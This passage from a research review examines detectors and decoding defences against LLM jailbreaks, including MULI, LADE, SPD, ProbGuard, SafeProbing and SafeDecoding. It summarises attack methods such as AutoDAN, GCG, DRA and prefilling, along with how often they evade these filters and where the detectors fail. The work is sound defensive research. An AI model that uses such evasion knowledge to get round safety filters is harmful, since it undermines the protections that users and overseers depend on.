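MULI also doesn't rely on "Sorry" consistently. Hu and colleagues sorted all tokens by weight and gave the position of several refusal tokens, for detectors with different training sets. In the table below, a position of 1% means that only 1% of tokens have a larger weight, so the token is strong evidence that a prompt is toxic. Tokens between about 15% and 85% usually have weights close to zero. (The paper's text describes the scale the other way round, but its formula gives this reading.)

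| Training set | "Sorry" | "Cannot" | "Unable" | "I" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 ToxicChat prompts | 6.8% | 23.5% | 38.7% | 0.3% |
| 100 ToxicChat prompts | 6.7% | 12.2% | 34.4% | 1.1% |
| 1,000 ToxicChat prompts | 52.7% | 4.9% | 6.4% | 16.2% |
| All ToxicChat training prompts | 80.4% | 0.6% | 0.1% | 6.4% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 2.4% | 9.8% | 3.7% | 1.4% |

When all the ToxicChat data is used, "Sorry" has almost no influence, while "Unable" and "Cannot" are among the most important tokens in the vocabulary. With LMSYS-Chat-1M, "Sorry" is influential again.

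"Sorry" may still be informative. Refusal tokens probably rise and fall together, and a penalty of this kind tends to keep one of several overlapping signals and drop the rest. Which one it keeps can depend on small differences in the data. Researchers therefore can't tell from the weights which tokens a jailbroken model raises, and would have to compare each token's probability directly.

The regression reached an AUPRC of 76.9 with the smallest training set, which had nine benign prompts and one toxic prompt. LlamaGuard's AUPRC was 70.1. Llama 2 probably shifts its first-token scores in a similar way for many kinds of toxic prompt, as it would if it had a general tendency to refuse them, because the regression could hardly have learned what different kinds of harm have in common from one example.

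### Detection with and without safety training

If safety training produces the signal, a detector should work better on models with more safety training. Hu and colleagues built detectors on a range of models and compared the detectors' performance with how well each model resisted human-written jailbreaks. The more resistant models generally gave better detectors, and Llama 2 gave the best. But Vicuna-7B, which is far easier to jailbreak than Llama 2, still gave a detector with an AUPRC of 88.5, compared with 91.4 for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2.

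Safety training also can't explain everything, because the detector built on GPT-2, which never learned to refuse, still worked. Using scores for the whole vocabulary, it reached an AUPRC of 63.5, compared with 54.0 for the "Cannot" logit alone in Llama 2, which did learn to refuse. The natural explanation is topic. A model trained only to predict text predicts different words after a message about drugs than after one about spreadsheets, and the regression can learn which words go with toxic prompts.

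Model size probably accounts for part of the gap between GPT-2 and Llama 2. Flan-T5 was trained to follow instructions, but its training didn't focus on refusing harmful ones. Its AUPRC still rose with size, from 49.7 in the smallest version to 73.0 in the large one and 78.0 in the largest one tested. Subtracting GPT-2's score from Llama 2's would therefore overstate the effect of safety training.

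MULI's false alarms also suggest that its scores reflect topic. Besides "Tell me something risque", the benign ToxicChat prompts with the highest scores were a request for "naughty lines" and one for an invented tweet by an adult-content creator. On LMSYS-Chat-1M, the highest-scoring benign prompt asked for a romantic lesbian story about a disabled woman. These requests contain words that are common in prompts people label toxic, but they seem unlikely to hurt anyone.

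Some of the errors on prompts labeled toxic reflect the labels more than the detector. One of the lowest-scoring of these prompts was "is there a reason to live or die?", which a detector of harmful requests might reasonably not flag.

### A comparison with alarming but harmless requests

Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge*, chose a more demanding comparison. Their detector, LADE, starts from 253 harmful requests and the safe but sensitive prompts of XSTest. They gave both sets to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and computed each token's average first-token probability on each set. They then kept the 500 tokens with the largest difference:

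$$\Delta(v) = |\mu_h(v) - \mu_b(v)|$$

Here $\mu_h(v)$ and $\mu_b(v)$ are the average probabilities of token $v$ on the harmful and harmless prompts. To classify a new prompt, LADE takes the probabilities of these 500 tokens, rescales them to add up to 1, and measures how close the result is to its five nearest neighbours among known harmful requests. If it is close enough, LADE blocks the prompt before the model answers. The known requests are all plainly worded, so LADE blocks a jailbreak prompt only if its first-token probabilities resemble those of an ordinary harmful request.

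With Llama 3, LADE blocked 87.7% of the plain harmful requests in the set that supplied its reference examples, and 6.8% of the XSTest prompts. Alarming vocabulary can't fully explain that gap. But Lee and colleagues chose the tokens using these same collections, so unseen prompts would probably be harder to separate.

LADE did worse on XSTest with other models. With the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, it blocked 52 of the 249 safe prompts (21%) but only 6 of 1,500 ordinary harmless prompts, such as exam questions and school mathematics problems. With the 13-billion-parameter version, it blocked 89 of the 249 (36%). A low false-alarm rate on ordinary prompts is therefore little evidence that a detector can recognise a harmless question about a dangerous subject.

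Lee and colleagues also tested whether refusal tokens alone were enough. They picked tokens like "Sorry", "I" and "As" separately for each of six models. Accuracy varied widely and was poor for Mistral-7B and Qwen2-7B. Adding the 500 other tokens improved accuracy for all six models, especially those for which refusal tokens alone had been least accurate.

This difference matters because of AutoDAN, an automated attack that evolves readable jailbreak prompts by trial and selection. The table shows how many of 50 AutoDAN prompts each model complied with when undefended, and how many got past LADE.

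| Model | Complied without a defence | Got past LADE |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 4 | 0 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0 | 1 |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 44 | 0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 39 | 15 |
| Gemma-7B-it | 42 | 41 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 45 | 2 |

(The paper describes the right-hand column as compliant responses. For Llama 3, however, the counts for all five attacks match the filter's misses in another of its tables, and a filter can't make a model comply more often.)

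Qwen2 and Mistral complied with nearly every AutoDAN prompt, yet almost all of the prompts were still detectable from the models' first-token patterns. Refusal tokens alone worked poorly for these two models, so the pattern probably wasn't mainly a raised "Sorry". The signal can also disappear, as it did for Gemma, which complied with 42 prompts, 41 of which got past the filter. Whether the first-token distribution still indicates harm therefore depends on the model and the attack. None of these tests includes a harmless request inside an AutoDAN prompt, so some of LADE's success could come from detecting the AutoDAN wrapper rather than the harmful request.

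Gemma also allows a cleaner comparison than GPT-2, because Google released the same 7-billion-parameter model before and after instruction and safety training. LADE's average accuracy was 0.68 on the base model and 0.94 on the trained one. Lee and colleagues call this direct evidence that the signal comes from safety training. But the later training also teaches the model to answer as an assistant, which changes the first word of almost every reply. In their standard set-up, the 500 tokens also come from Llama 3, so a base model's accuracy depends on how well it matches the behavior of a safety-trained model.

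LADE's results on the base model were also inconsistent, identifying none of the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, a standard test set, but 80% of those in another set. The model seems to have been reacting more to the phrasing of the requests than to their harmfulness.

Lee and colleagues also compared LADE's accuracy at different token positions in the answer. It was right 96.6% of the time using the first token's distribution, 92.2% using the second's and 84.5% using the third's. Adding the later positions to the first didn't help. This fits the idea that safety training mostly changes an answer's opening words, but the test measured how well LADE tells prompts apart, not whether a warning might come up later in an answer.

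### Detectors that ignore which tokens are probable

Other detectors ignore token identity and use only the shape of the distribution. If such a detector works, a jailbreak must be changing the model's output, but the change needn't involve refusal tokens.

In *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!*, Chen, Xia and colleagues (2025) detect jailbreaks with a method that starts from the probability of the most probable first token, which they call the model's confidence. They expected confidence to be lower for jailbreaks, because the request to answer conflicts with safety training. For AutoDAN prompts on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, confidence alone separated jailbreaks from benign prompts with an AUROC of 0.87. On Vicuna-7B the AUROC was 0.16, below the 0.5 expected from guessing, because Vicuna was usually more confident on jailbreaks than on benign prompts. AutoDAN optimises its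 prompts to make a compliant opening as probable as possible, and on Vicuna this seems to have left little of the expected conflict.

Chen and colleagues improved the detector by adding a short instruction before each prompt, such as "You are a good Assistant", and by changing the temperature. Temperature can change which of two prompts gets the more confident prediction. In their example, logits of 10, 9 and 1 give the top token a probability of 0.73, and logits of 10, 8 and 8 give it 0.79. At a temperature of 2, these probabilities become 0.62 and 0.58. A higher temperature therefore lowers the top token's probability more when a prompt has many moderately strong alternatives, as a jailbreak may have. The full method reached 0.80 on Vicuna-7B. When an attacker knew the detector and the model and optimised against both, it fell to 0.48, which is no better than guessing.

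Candogan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Single-pass Detection of Jailbreaking Input in Large Language Models*, tested only jailbreaks that had worked, which avoids the problem of open refusals. Their detector, SPD, takes the 50 highest log-probabilities at each of the first five positions, sorted by size, and gives all 250 to a standard classifier. On Llama 2 it caught 99.75% of GCG attacks and every AutoDAN attack, with false-alarm rates of at most 0.25%. On the 13-billion-parameter Vicuna it caught 93.7% of attacks and wrongly flagged about 12% of harmless prompts.

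These are the strongest results for successful jailbreaks, but another experiment suggests that SPD recognises types of attack rather than harm. Candogan and colleagues trained it on one attack and tested it on others, all aimed at Vicuna. When trained on GCG, it caught 98% of GCG prompts and none of the AutoDAN prompts. When trained on AutoDAN, it caught 98.5% of AutoDAN prompts and none of the GCG prompts. Both attacks drew their harmful requests from the same published lists, and only the surrounding text differed much. A detector that recognised harm should have caught at least some of the other attack's prompts.

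SPD's false alarms on Vicuna support this. After training on ordinary harmless questions, SPD flagged 67.6% of harmless coding prompts as attacks. Adding 200 coding prompts to the training data cut this to 8.6%. On Llama 2, the rate was 0.2% even without the added prompts.

SPD is also one of the few such detectors tested on larger, closed models. OpenAI's interface showed only the five most probable tokens at each position, so Candogan and colleagues used 25 positions instead of five. On GPT-4, SPD caught 34 of 40 successful attacks and wrongly flagged 9.5% of harmless prompts. The top five tokens can show that the alternatives to "Sure" are unusually probable, but not whether "Sorry" has risen from rank 5,000 to rank 50.

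### Guard models that use the probabilities

A detector can work without refusal tokens. *SelfGrader* (2026) asks a guard model to grade how malicious a prompt is with a single number, then reads the logits of the number tokens at the first position. These logits measure the guard model's assessment of the prompt, not whether a model answering the same prompt ranks refusal tokens higher.

Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *ProbGuard*, trained a guard model to estimate how likely an unfinished answer is to turn out unsafe. To create training targets, they stopped a model after the first few tokens of its answer, sampled 16 continuations and had a judge model label each one safe or unsafe. The target is the share of unsafe continuations:

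$$\tilde{C}_k = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{n=1}^{16} J(R_n)$$

Here $k$ is the number of tokens already written, $R_n$ is a complete answer, and $J$ is 1 if the judge labels that answer unsafe and 0 otherwise. If the judge labels 12 of the 16 continuations unsafe, the target is 0.75.

The guard model receives the user's prompt and a summary of the next-token distribution at each step so far. To make the summary, ProbGuard takes the 50 most probable tokens, turns each into a vector that represents its meaning, and averages the vectors in proportion to the tokens' probabilities:

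$$z_i = \sum_{j=1}^{50} \bar{p}_{ij}\, e_{ij}$$

Here $e_{ij}$ is the vector for candidate $j$ at step $i$, and $\bar{p}_{ij}$ is its probability, rescaled so that the 50 probabilities add up to 1.

Huang and colleagues tested ProbGuard on Qwen3-8B with six jailbreak attacks, each applied to 100 requests from AdvBench. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded 53.83% of the time on average. When ProbGuard could stop the answer after ten tokens, the rate fell to 0.83%.

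That reduction is impressive, but it is little evidence about leftover refusal tokens. Huang and colleagues also trained a version that received only the tokens the model had chosen, without the probabilities of the alternatives. They compared the versions by Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the target, so lower is better. On Qwen3-8B, the score was 0.0159 with chosen tokens alone and 0.0141 with full distributions, which correspond to typical errors of about 0.126 and 0.119 on a scale from 0 to 1. The gap was wider on Llama 3 (0.0286 against 0.0227). On a second measure, of how closely predicted risks match the targets on average, the version with only chosen tokens did slightly better on two of the three models.

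The small gap isn't surprising. An answer's first ten tokens usually show whether the model is complying, as with "Sure, here is a step-by-step guide to". The guard model also receives the prompt and can use it to classify the request, and the paper includes no version with the prompt alone. The averaging may also hide information about low-probability tokens. If "Sure" has a probability of 0.98 and "Sorry" has 0.001, the summary vector is almost identical to the vector for "Sure". ProbGuard weights tokens by raw probability, and MULI failed at strict thresholds when it used raw probabilities as input.

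ProbGuard's test also used only harmful requests, and Huang and colleagues don't report how often ProbGuard stops answers to harmless ones. The 5.8% false-positive rate in their paper is for the judge model that labelled the continuations, not ProbGuard. A guard that stopped every answer would cut attack success to zero, so the fall to 0.83% doesn't show that the output probabilities distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

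## Whether a warning becomes likely in the middle of a harmful answer

A detector that checks only the first few tokens misses a warning that becomes likely later, and a jailbroken answer may run to hundreds of tokens. SafeProbing, a defence by Zhao and colleagues, checks for a warning while the model is still writing.

### How SafeProbing works

While the model generates an answer, SafeProbing picks 20% of the decoding steps at random. At each of these steps it copies the text so far, appends "Note that this is" to the copy, and computes the model's average loss on the words "illegal and unethical":

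$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln P(d_i \mid x,\; y_{1:t},\; s,\; d_{<i})$$

Here $x$ is the user's prompt, $y_{1:t}$ is the answer up to step $t$, $s$ is the added phrase "Note that this is", and $d_1$ to $d_n$ are the tokens of "illegal and unethical". The user never sees the added words. A lower loss means the model assigns the warning a higher probability. If the loss at any check falls below a threshold, SafeProbing stops the answer and returns a fixed refusal.

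The loss is easier to interpret when converted to $e^{-\mathcal{L}}$, the geometric mean probability per token. A loss of 0.58 corresponds to a probability of about 0.56, a loss of 2.0 to about 0.14, and a loss of 4.39 to about 0.01. The probability of the whole phrase is lower, about 1 in 400 for a three-token phrase with a loss of 2.0.

SafeProbing also measures the loss only on "illegal and unethical", the words that follow "Note that this is". The probability that the model writes the full sentence unprompted is the probability of "Note that this is" multiplied by the probability of "illegal and unethical" after it. If, halfway through an answer, the model would begin "Note that this is" one time in a million, the warning would be extremely unlikely even if the loss on its last words were close to zero. A low loss therefore shows that the model would probably finish the warning if something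 made it begin the sentence, but not that a warning ranks near the top of the next-token distribution at that point.

### Results with the original models

Zhao and colleagues tested SafeProbing with the original model doing the checks and with a copy they had fine-tuned for the job. Only the original model's results are evidence of what ordinary training had left in place.

The main tests used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 and three jailbreak attacks. AutoDAN-Turbo uses language models to build a library of jailbreak strategies. DRA disguises the harmful request and gets the model to reconstruct it. ReNeLLM nests the request inside another task, such as filling in a table. The table below gives the average defence success rate over the three attacks, as judged by Llama Guard 3, and the number of safe XSTest prompts, out of about 250, that SafeProbing refused.

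| Threshold | Probability per token | Qwen: defence success | Qwen: over-refusals | Mistral: defence success | Mistral: over-refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.37 | 75.1% | 10 | 69.5% | 2 |
| 1.5 | 0.22 | 84.7% | 15 | 80.4% | 4 |
| 2.0 | 0.14 | 90.3% | 23 | 87.4% | 17 |
| 2.5 | 0.08 | 93.1% | 38 | 93.1% | 51 |

At the main threshold of 2.0, SafeProbing got 90.3% on Qwen and wrongly refused about 9% of the safe prompts. Without a defence, Qwen's output was safe for 17.6% of the jailbreak prompts on average, so the checks caught about 88% of the harmful answers. (SafeDecoding, which changes only the first two tokens, reached at most 38% on Qwen under any of these attacks.)

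The warning was almost as good a signal in Mistral as in Qwen, even though Mistral had little safety training. With no defence, Mistral gave harmful answers to more than half of the plainly worded requests in AdvBench, while Qwen refused nearly all of them. If the warning came from a habit of refusing learned in safety training, it should have been a much weaker signal in Mistral. The habit may instead come from warnings in the ordinary text that both models learned from first. The obvious test would be a base model, but Zhao and colleagues tried only models already trained to follow instructions.

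The signal was less dependable on other models. With the threshold still at 2.0 and a different set of harmful requests, defence success was between 89% and 100% for Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and GLM-4-9B under AutoDAN-Turbo, ReNeLLM and a fourth attack. Under DRA it was 48%, 50% and 55%. After allowing for answers that were already safe, the checks caught fewer than half of the harmful answers that DRA produced on each of these models. The loss alone can't show whether the disguise also kept the model from detecting the harm while it was answering, or whether the model represented the harm in a way that didn't affect this phrase.

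For vision-language models, which take images as well as text, attacks can be compared with harmless inputs without using a threshold. The models were again the original versions, and three attacks used images to get harmful answers. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the average of the lowest loss in each answer was 0.71, 1.12 and 1.70 under the three attacks and 4.74 for harmless inputs. These losses correspond to probabilities per token of about 0.18 to 0.49 under attack and 0.009 for harmless inputs. LLaVA-1.5, an older 7-billion-parameter model, had a smaller gap, with averages of 1.48 to 1.74 under attack and 3.70 for harmless inputs.

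### Results after fine-tuning

To widen the gap between harmful and harmless answers, Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of each model on 600 answers that people had labelled as harmful or harmless, 300 further harmless examples and 100 ordinary instruction-following samples. They converted the loss on the complete sentence "Note that this is illegal and unethical" into a score between 0 and 1:

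$$f(\mathcal{L}) = \frac{2}{1+e^{\beta \mathcal{L}}}$$

The score is 1 when the loss is zero and falls towards 0 as the loss grows, at a rate set by the constant $\beta$. Training pushed the score towards 1 after harmful answers and towards 0 after harmless ones, so the model learned to assign this exact sentence a high probability after harmful text.

After fine-tuning, defence success at the same threshold rose from 90.3% to 93.1% on Qwen and from 87.4% to 97.8% on Mistral. Over-refusals fell from 23 to 18 on Qwen and from 17 to 11 on Mistral. The original Qwen can also reach 93.1% with a looser threshold, but then it refuses 38 safe prompts. Fine-tuning seems to have mostly sharpened an existing signal in Qwen and added more in Mistral.

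The original model still writes the answers and the fine-tuned copy only checks them, so SafeProbing had almost no effect on the quality of answers to harmless requests. But this division also means that a high success rate for the fine-tuned copy is evidence of how well a trained detector works, much as it would be for a separate guard model.

### When the warning becomes likely

The main result about timing comes from the fine-tuned copies. The table lists the defence success rate with no defence, with one check after the complete answer, and with checks at 5% of the decoding steps.

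| Model | Attack | No defence | Check at the end | Checks at 5% of steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | AutoDAN-Turbo | 26.7% | 28.8% | 93.1% |
| Qwen | ReNeLLM | 20.4% | 33.1% | 81.5% |
| Qwen | DRA | 5.6% | 61.5% | 93.3% |
| Mistral | AutoDAN-Turbo | 15.2% | 86.9% | 98.8% |
| Mistral | ReNeLLM | 0.8% | 75.6% | 93.7% |
| Mistral | DRA | 15.6% | 91.0% | 98.1% |

For Qwen under AutoDAN-Turbo, a check at the end caught only about 3% of the harmful answers, while checks along the way caught about 90%. The difference was much smaller for Mistral, where the check at the end already worked well. Checking more often improved detection only a little. Checks at 20% of steps caught 96.0% of Qwen's harmful answers under AutoDAN-Turbo, but generation took 48% longer than with no defence, compared with 12% longer for checks at 5% of steps.

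Zhao and colleagues conclude that probing works best while the model is producing the harmful content. Two of their examples show that the effect is local, though they don't state whether the values come from the original or the fine-tuned model. In a guide to identity theft, the loss on the warning was 4.37 after a general introduction, fell to between 0.07 and 0.23 in the list of methods, and rose to 5.29 after a closing sentence about how organisations can protect themselves. These losses correspond to per-token probabilities of about 0.01, 0.79 to 0.93, and 0.005.

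Much of the pattern probably arises because "this" in "Note that this is" normally refers to whatever came just before. "Illegal and unethical" is a correct description after a sentence about buying stolen data, but it would be wrong after a sentence about protecting customers. So the high loss at the end of an answer isn't evidence that the model has lost information about the harm. Low loss in the middle requires only a correct description of the last sentence, so it isn't evidence that the model has assessed the whole answer.

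The other example is an answer that filled in a table of steps for breaking into a database. The loss was 0.37 and 0.62 after two of the middle steps, but 5.91 after one of the last rows, which told the reader to include a disclaimer about legality. A warning can be improbable because the answer has just given one, which is another reason not to treat a high loss as a sign that the model fails to recognise harm.

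Part of the timing effect also comes from the number of checks. SafeProbing stops an answer if any one check is below the threshold, so more checks mean more chances to stop it. If 5% of tokens are checked, a 500-token answer gets 25 checks. If each check on a harmless answer had a 1% chance of a false alarm and the checks were independent, 22% of harmless answers would set off at least one. A fair comparison between one check and many would hold the false-alarm rate per answer constant, which the table above doesn't do.

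There is some evidence that extra chances don't explain everything. Zhao and colleagues plotted losses for harmful and benign answers using the original Qwen. The two groups overlapped considerably when the plot used the loss at the end of the answer, and much less when it used the lowest loss during the answer. Using the lowest value reduces the loss for benign answers too, so the loss for harmful answers must have dropped further for the groups to separate. The original model therefore also seems to show a timing effect, although its published success rates don't include a version with a check only at the end.

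### Other words for the same warning

Zhao and colleagues found the gap between "illegal and unethical" and "against the law" by testing four phrases on the original Qwen. For each answer to an AutoDAN prompt, they recorded each phrase's lowest loss during generation.

| Ending of "Note that this is" | Average loss | Probability per token | Middle 80% of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| illegal and unethical | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.11 to 1.41 |
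| against the law | 2.28 | 0.10 | 1.37 to 3.26 |
| unethical and dangerous | 2.97 | 0.05 | 2.02 to 3.88 |
| not allowed and harmful | 4.39 | 0.01 | 3.76 to 4.96 |

At a threshold of 2.0, "illegal and unethical" would flag more than 90% of these answers. "Against the law" would flag fewer than half, since the median loss was 2.15, and "unethical and dangerous" fewer than 10%. "Not allowed and harmful" would flag almost none. Someone who tested only the last phrase might have concluded that Qwen had no awareness of safety.

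The phrase "not allowed and harmful" describes these answers as well as the other phrases do, but hardly anyone would write it. The result for this phrase therefore fits a verbal habit better than a general judgement of harm.

But the differences are weaker evidence for habit than they seem, because the phrases compete for probability. If "illegal" gets 0.7 after "Note that this is", the probabilities of all other words add up to only 0.3. A model that detected the harm perfectly but usually described it with the same phrase would produce the same table.

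The comparison also lacks harmless answers, but the published examples suggest how much more probable "illegal and unethical" becomes when an answer is harmful. Its loss was between 7.9 and 10.0 after sentences in an answer to a school arithmetic problem and one about acne treatment. If 9 is typical, the phrase was about 4,500 times as probable per token in the AutoDAN answers. Nobody has published the loss of "not allowed and harmful" after harmless text. If it were 12, that phrase would have become about 2,000 times as probable per token in the harmful answers, despite its loss of 4.39 there, and the case for a mere stock phrase would look much weaker. If it were 5, the phrase would have become less than twice as probable.

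### The harmless answers

SafeProbing's prefix, "Note that this is", invites a caveat, and taking the lowest loss over many checks gives more chances to find the expected one, so a sceptic could say that the method itself produces the warning. The best reply is that harmless answers get the same prefix and the same number of checks but rarely trigger a detection. Even with checks at 20% of steps, the original Qwen and Mistral flagged only 23 and 17 of the XSTest prompts. These prompts contain alarming words, so a response to vocabulary alone should have caused many more false alarms.

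XSTest is only a partial test, however, because its questions sound dangerous but good answers to them often don't. An answer about stealing a car in a video game, for example, would mostly describe a game. A harder test would use harmless answers that describe real crimes, such as advice to a shopkeeper on how card fraud works. "Note that this is illegal" would be a sensible addition to that advice, so a loss near zero would wrongly mark the answer as harmful even though it correctly reflected the subject. If SafeProbing flagged such answers as often as real instructions for fraud, that would support a version of the sensitive topic explanation in which the signal reflects the model's knowledge of which acts are crimes.

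### Refusals further into an answer

Models seldom refuse once a harmful answer is under way. *Any-Depth Alignment* tested this by starting each model's answer with harmful text from another model and searching the next 50 tokens for refusal phrases. After about 25 tokens of harmful text, the refusal rate on AdvBench fell from nearly 100% to below 10% for several models. Gemma-2-9B refused 0.4% of the requests after 500 tokens. Claude Sonnet 4, a much stronger closed model, refused fewer than a quarter after 100 tokens.

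The refusals returned when the researchers inserted the assistant header, the marker that normally comes between a user's message and the model's answer. Every 100 tokens or so, their defence copies the unfinished answer, adds the header and lets the model write up to 20 tokens. If those tokens contain a refusal, the defence stops the answer. After 500 tokens of harmful text, Gemma-2-9B refused between 79% and 94% of requests, depending on the test set, and Claude Sonnet 4 refused more than 95%. On XSTest, the false-alarm rate for Gemma was 6.2%.

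This method is a useful complement to SafeProbing, which supplies the opening of the warning at the current position in the answer. The header instead gives the model a new starting position, with no hint of a warning. The result is still consistent with habit, since safety training mostly teaches models to refuse directly after that header. The model may also have been refusing the original request rather than its own half-written answer, because the request was still in the text and was plainly worded in these tests.

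The same paper trained simple classifiers on the model's internal activity at the inserted header, and these distinguished harmful from harmless answers with over 99.5% accuracy across several model families. Classifiers that used the last token of the answer did consistently worse, and for Llama-3.1-8B an inserted line break carried much less of the signal than header tokens did. Information about harm is therefore present partway through an answer, but it is easiest to read where a model would normally decide whether to refuse. The probe scores in *Before the Last Token* similarly depended on position within jailbreak prompts.

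Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, examined why the opening of a harmful answer affects the rest so strongly. Starting the answer with "Sure, here is" cut Qwen2.5-1.5B's refusals from 100 in 100 requests to 3. Kwon then strengthened a pattern of internal activity associated with harmful prompts at different points in a short stretch of the answer, made up of the forced opening and the next 18 tokens. Doing this in the first half of the stretch brought refusals back to 42%, about as high as doing it throughout (41%). Doing it in the second half brought back only 6%, even at double strength. Because the stretch was so short, the experiment can't show what happens hundreds of tokens later. Random patterns of the same strength also restored 14% of refusals on average in the main test, so some of the effect was general disruption.

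Kwon's control on a base model is the more important result for SafeProbing. Blocking attention from the early part of the answer to "Sure, here is" reduced harmful content from 64% to 25%, while blocking an equal amount of attention elsewhere left it at 64%. A base model has no refusals to suppress, so the opening's effect must come at least partly from ordinary text continuation. This supports the drive for coherence that Zhao and colleagues describe, but it also shows that harmful text can continue in the same way when there is no safety training to overcome.

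In diffusion language models, a refusal can start to form and then disappear. *Beyond Token Positions* detected a refusal signal at some step in 98% of the unsafe answers by one such model, LLaDA, but only 4.1% kept a refusal token in the answer. For safe answers, the figures were 100% and 98%. The signals also had a shorter average persistence in unsafe answers (7.4) than in safe ones (21.3). For a second model, Dream, 96% of unsafe answers had a signal and 2% kept it. These are the clearest measurements of refusal tokens rising in answers that turn out harmful, but most of the activity came in the earliest steps. They don't show whether "Sorry" would rise in the middle of an answer that a model writes from left to right.

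An answer can also become harmful later when a refusal was likely at the start. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026), which develops a defence for models fine-tuned on harmful data, grouped requests by the probability that the answer would open with a refusal. Among 68 requests with a probability between 0.6 and 0.9, 52 led to harmful content later in the answer. Harmful fine-tuning may have made the models less likely to stop after apologising, so the proportion in ordinary jailbreaks could be very different.

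### Models that reason before answering

Reasoning models write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer, and researchers can look for refusals there too. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) tracked six open-weight Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models through this stage. A probe could detect whether the request was harmful at every sampled position, although less well in the middle of the reasoning. The models' internal push towards refusal was weak a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the reasoning, then jumped at the start of the answer. If the same is true of ordinary answers, a low probability of "Sorry" in the middle of a text would be weak evidence about whether the model still has information about harm.

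*Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) reports that in reasoning models with weak safety training, a probe's refusal score stays high for most of the reasoning and then drops sharply over the last few tokens before the answer. In models with better safety training, including Qwen3, the score drops little or not at all, and may even rise. This paper measures a probe's reading while the other measures an effect on the output, but both find that the outcome changes most at the boundary before the answer.

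The decision to refuse can also come much earlier. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) studied four open-weight reasoning models and found that fixing the text of the reasoning removed much of the variation in whether a model refused. In models trained on the outputs of a larger reasoning model, small differences in the first sentence of the reasoning could completely determine whether the model refused. A refusal score may therefore stay high until the last few tokens even when the opening sentence had already determined the outcome. A probe that reads such a score could be picking up the harmfulness of the request long after it has stopped affecting the answer.

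## How SafeDecoding raises refusal tokens during decoding

SafeDecoding, the defence that Xu and colleagues built on their 2024 observation about refusal tokens, changes the model's next-token probabilities, whereas SafeProbing only uses them to determine whether to stop the answer. If "Sorry" is already among the candidate tokens, a small increase in its probability might be enough to make the model output it.

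SafeDecoding is old by the field's standards, and its 2024 tests covered only 7-billion-parameter models. How it calculates token probabilities still matters for harm recognition, because the calculation determines whether the surviving refusal tokens contribute to the defense.

### Training the expert model

SafeDecoding uses two models. One is the original model, which the method protects. The other is the expert model, a copy of the original that Xu and colleagues fine-tuned to refuse. To create the training data, they collected 36 harmful queries in 18 categories, such as fraud, weapons and self-harm, and avoided wording that resembled the AdvBench requests they would later use for testing. They had the original model answer each query twice and kept an answer only if GPT-4 judged that it explicitly refused. This gives at most 72 examples. (The main text of the paper gives 32 queries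 in 16 categories, but the appendix lists all 18 by name.)

They then fine-tuned the copy with LoRA, which trains small add-on matrices and leaves the original parameters unchanged. Training consisted of two passes through the examples and took less than a minute.

The expert learns from the original model's own refusals because refusals from a public dataset would open with different words. Fine-tuning on those could shift the expert's first-token probabilities so far that the two models had few likely tokens in common, and the next step depends on that overlap. Dolphin, an "uncensored" model, would hardly refuse anything, so Xu and colleagues temporarily gave it a system prompt telling it to reject every request and explain why.

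The 72 examples include no harmless requests. The expert has therefore practised refusing but has had no practice in deciding when not to.

### Finding the tokens both models rank highly

At each of the first two steps of the answer, SafeDecoding runs both models on the same text and sorts each model's tokens by probability. It takes the top $k$ tokens from each list and keeps the ones that appear in both:

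$$\mathcal{V}^{(c)} = \mathcal{V}^{k} \cap \mathcal{V}'^{k}$$

Here $\mathcal{V}^{k}$ is the set of the original model's top $k$ tokens, and $\mathcal{V}'^{k}$ is the same set for the expert model. SafeDecoding uses the smallest $k$ for which the two sets share at least $c$ tokens. The main tests used $c = 5$.

Suppose a jailbreak has worked on the original model, and the two models have these top six first tokens. The numbers are invented.

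| Place | Original model | Expert model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sure (0.900) | I (0.500) |
| 2 | I (0.040) | Sorry (0.350) |
| 3 | Sorry (0.020) | Sure (0.100) |
| 4 | Here (0.015) | As (0.020) |
| 5 | As (0.010) | Unfortunately (0.010) |
| 6 | To (0.005) | Here (0.008) |

Both lists have the same top three tokens, in a different order. Extending the lists to fifth place adds "As" as a fourth shared token, and extending them to sixth place adds "Here" as a fifth. SafeDecoding stops there. "Unfortunately" would be a good way to begin a refusal, but SafeDecoding excludes it because it isn't in the original model's top six.

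An earlier method, *DExperts* (2021), also limits the experts' influence to a short list of tokens. It controls the style and content of generated text by combining a base model's output with that of other models, and it allows only the base model's top-ranked tokens. This stops the experts from introducing odd tokens that the base model gives a very low probability. SafeDecoding's list is stricter because a token must rank high in both models.

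### Scoring the shared tokens

SafeDecoding gives each token on the shared list a new score:

$$\text{score}(x) = p(x) + \alpha\,\big(p'(x) - p(x)\big)$$

Here $p(x)$ is the token's probability in the original model, $p'(x)$ is its probability in the expert, and $\alpha$ sets how far to move. At $\alpha = 0$ the score is the original model's probability, and at $\alpha = 1$ it is the expert's. Xu and colleagues used $\alpha = 3$, which moves past the expert by twice the distance between the two models. For the example, this gives:

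| Token | Original | Expert | Change | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure | 0.900 | 0.100 | −0.800 | −1.50 |
| I | 0.040 | 0.500 | +0.460 | 1.42 |
| Sorry | 0.020 | 0.350 | +0.330 | 1.01 |
| As | 0.010 | 0.020 | +0.010 | 0.04 |
| Here | 0.015 | 0.008 | −0.007 | −0.006 |

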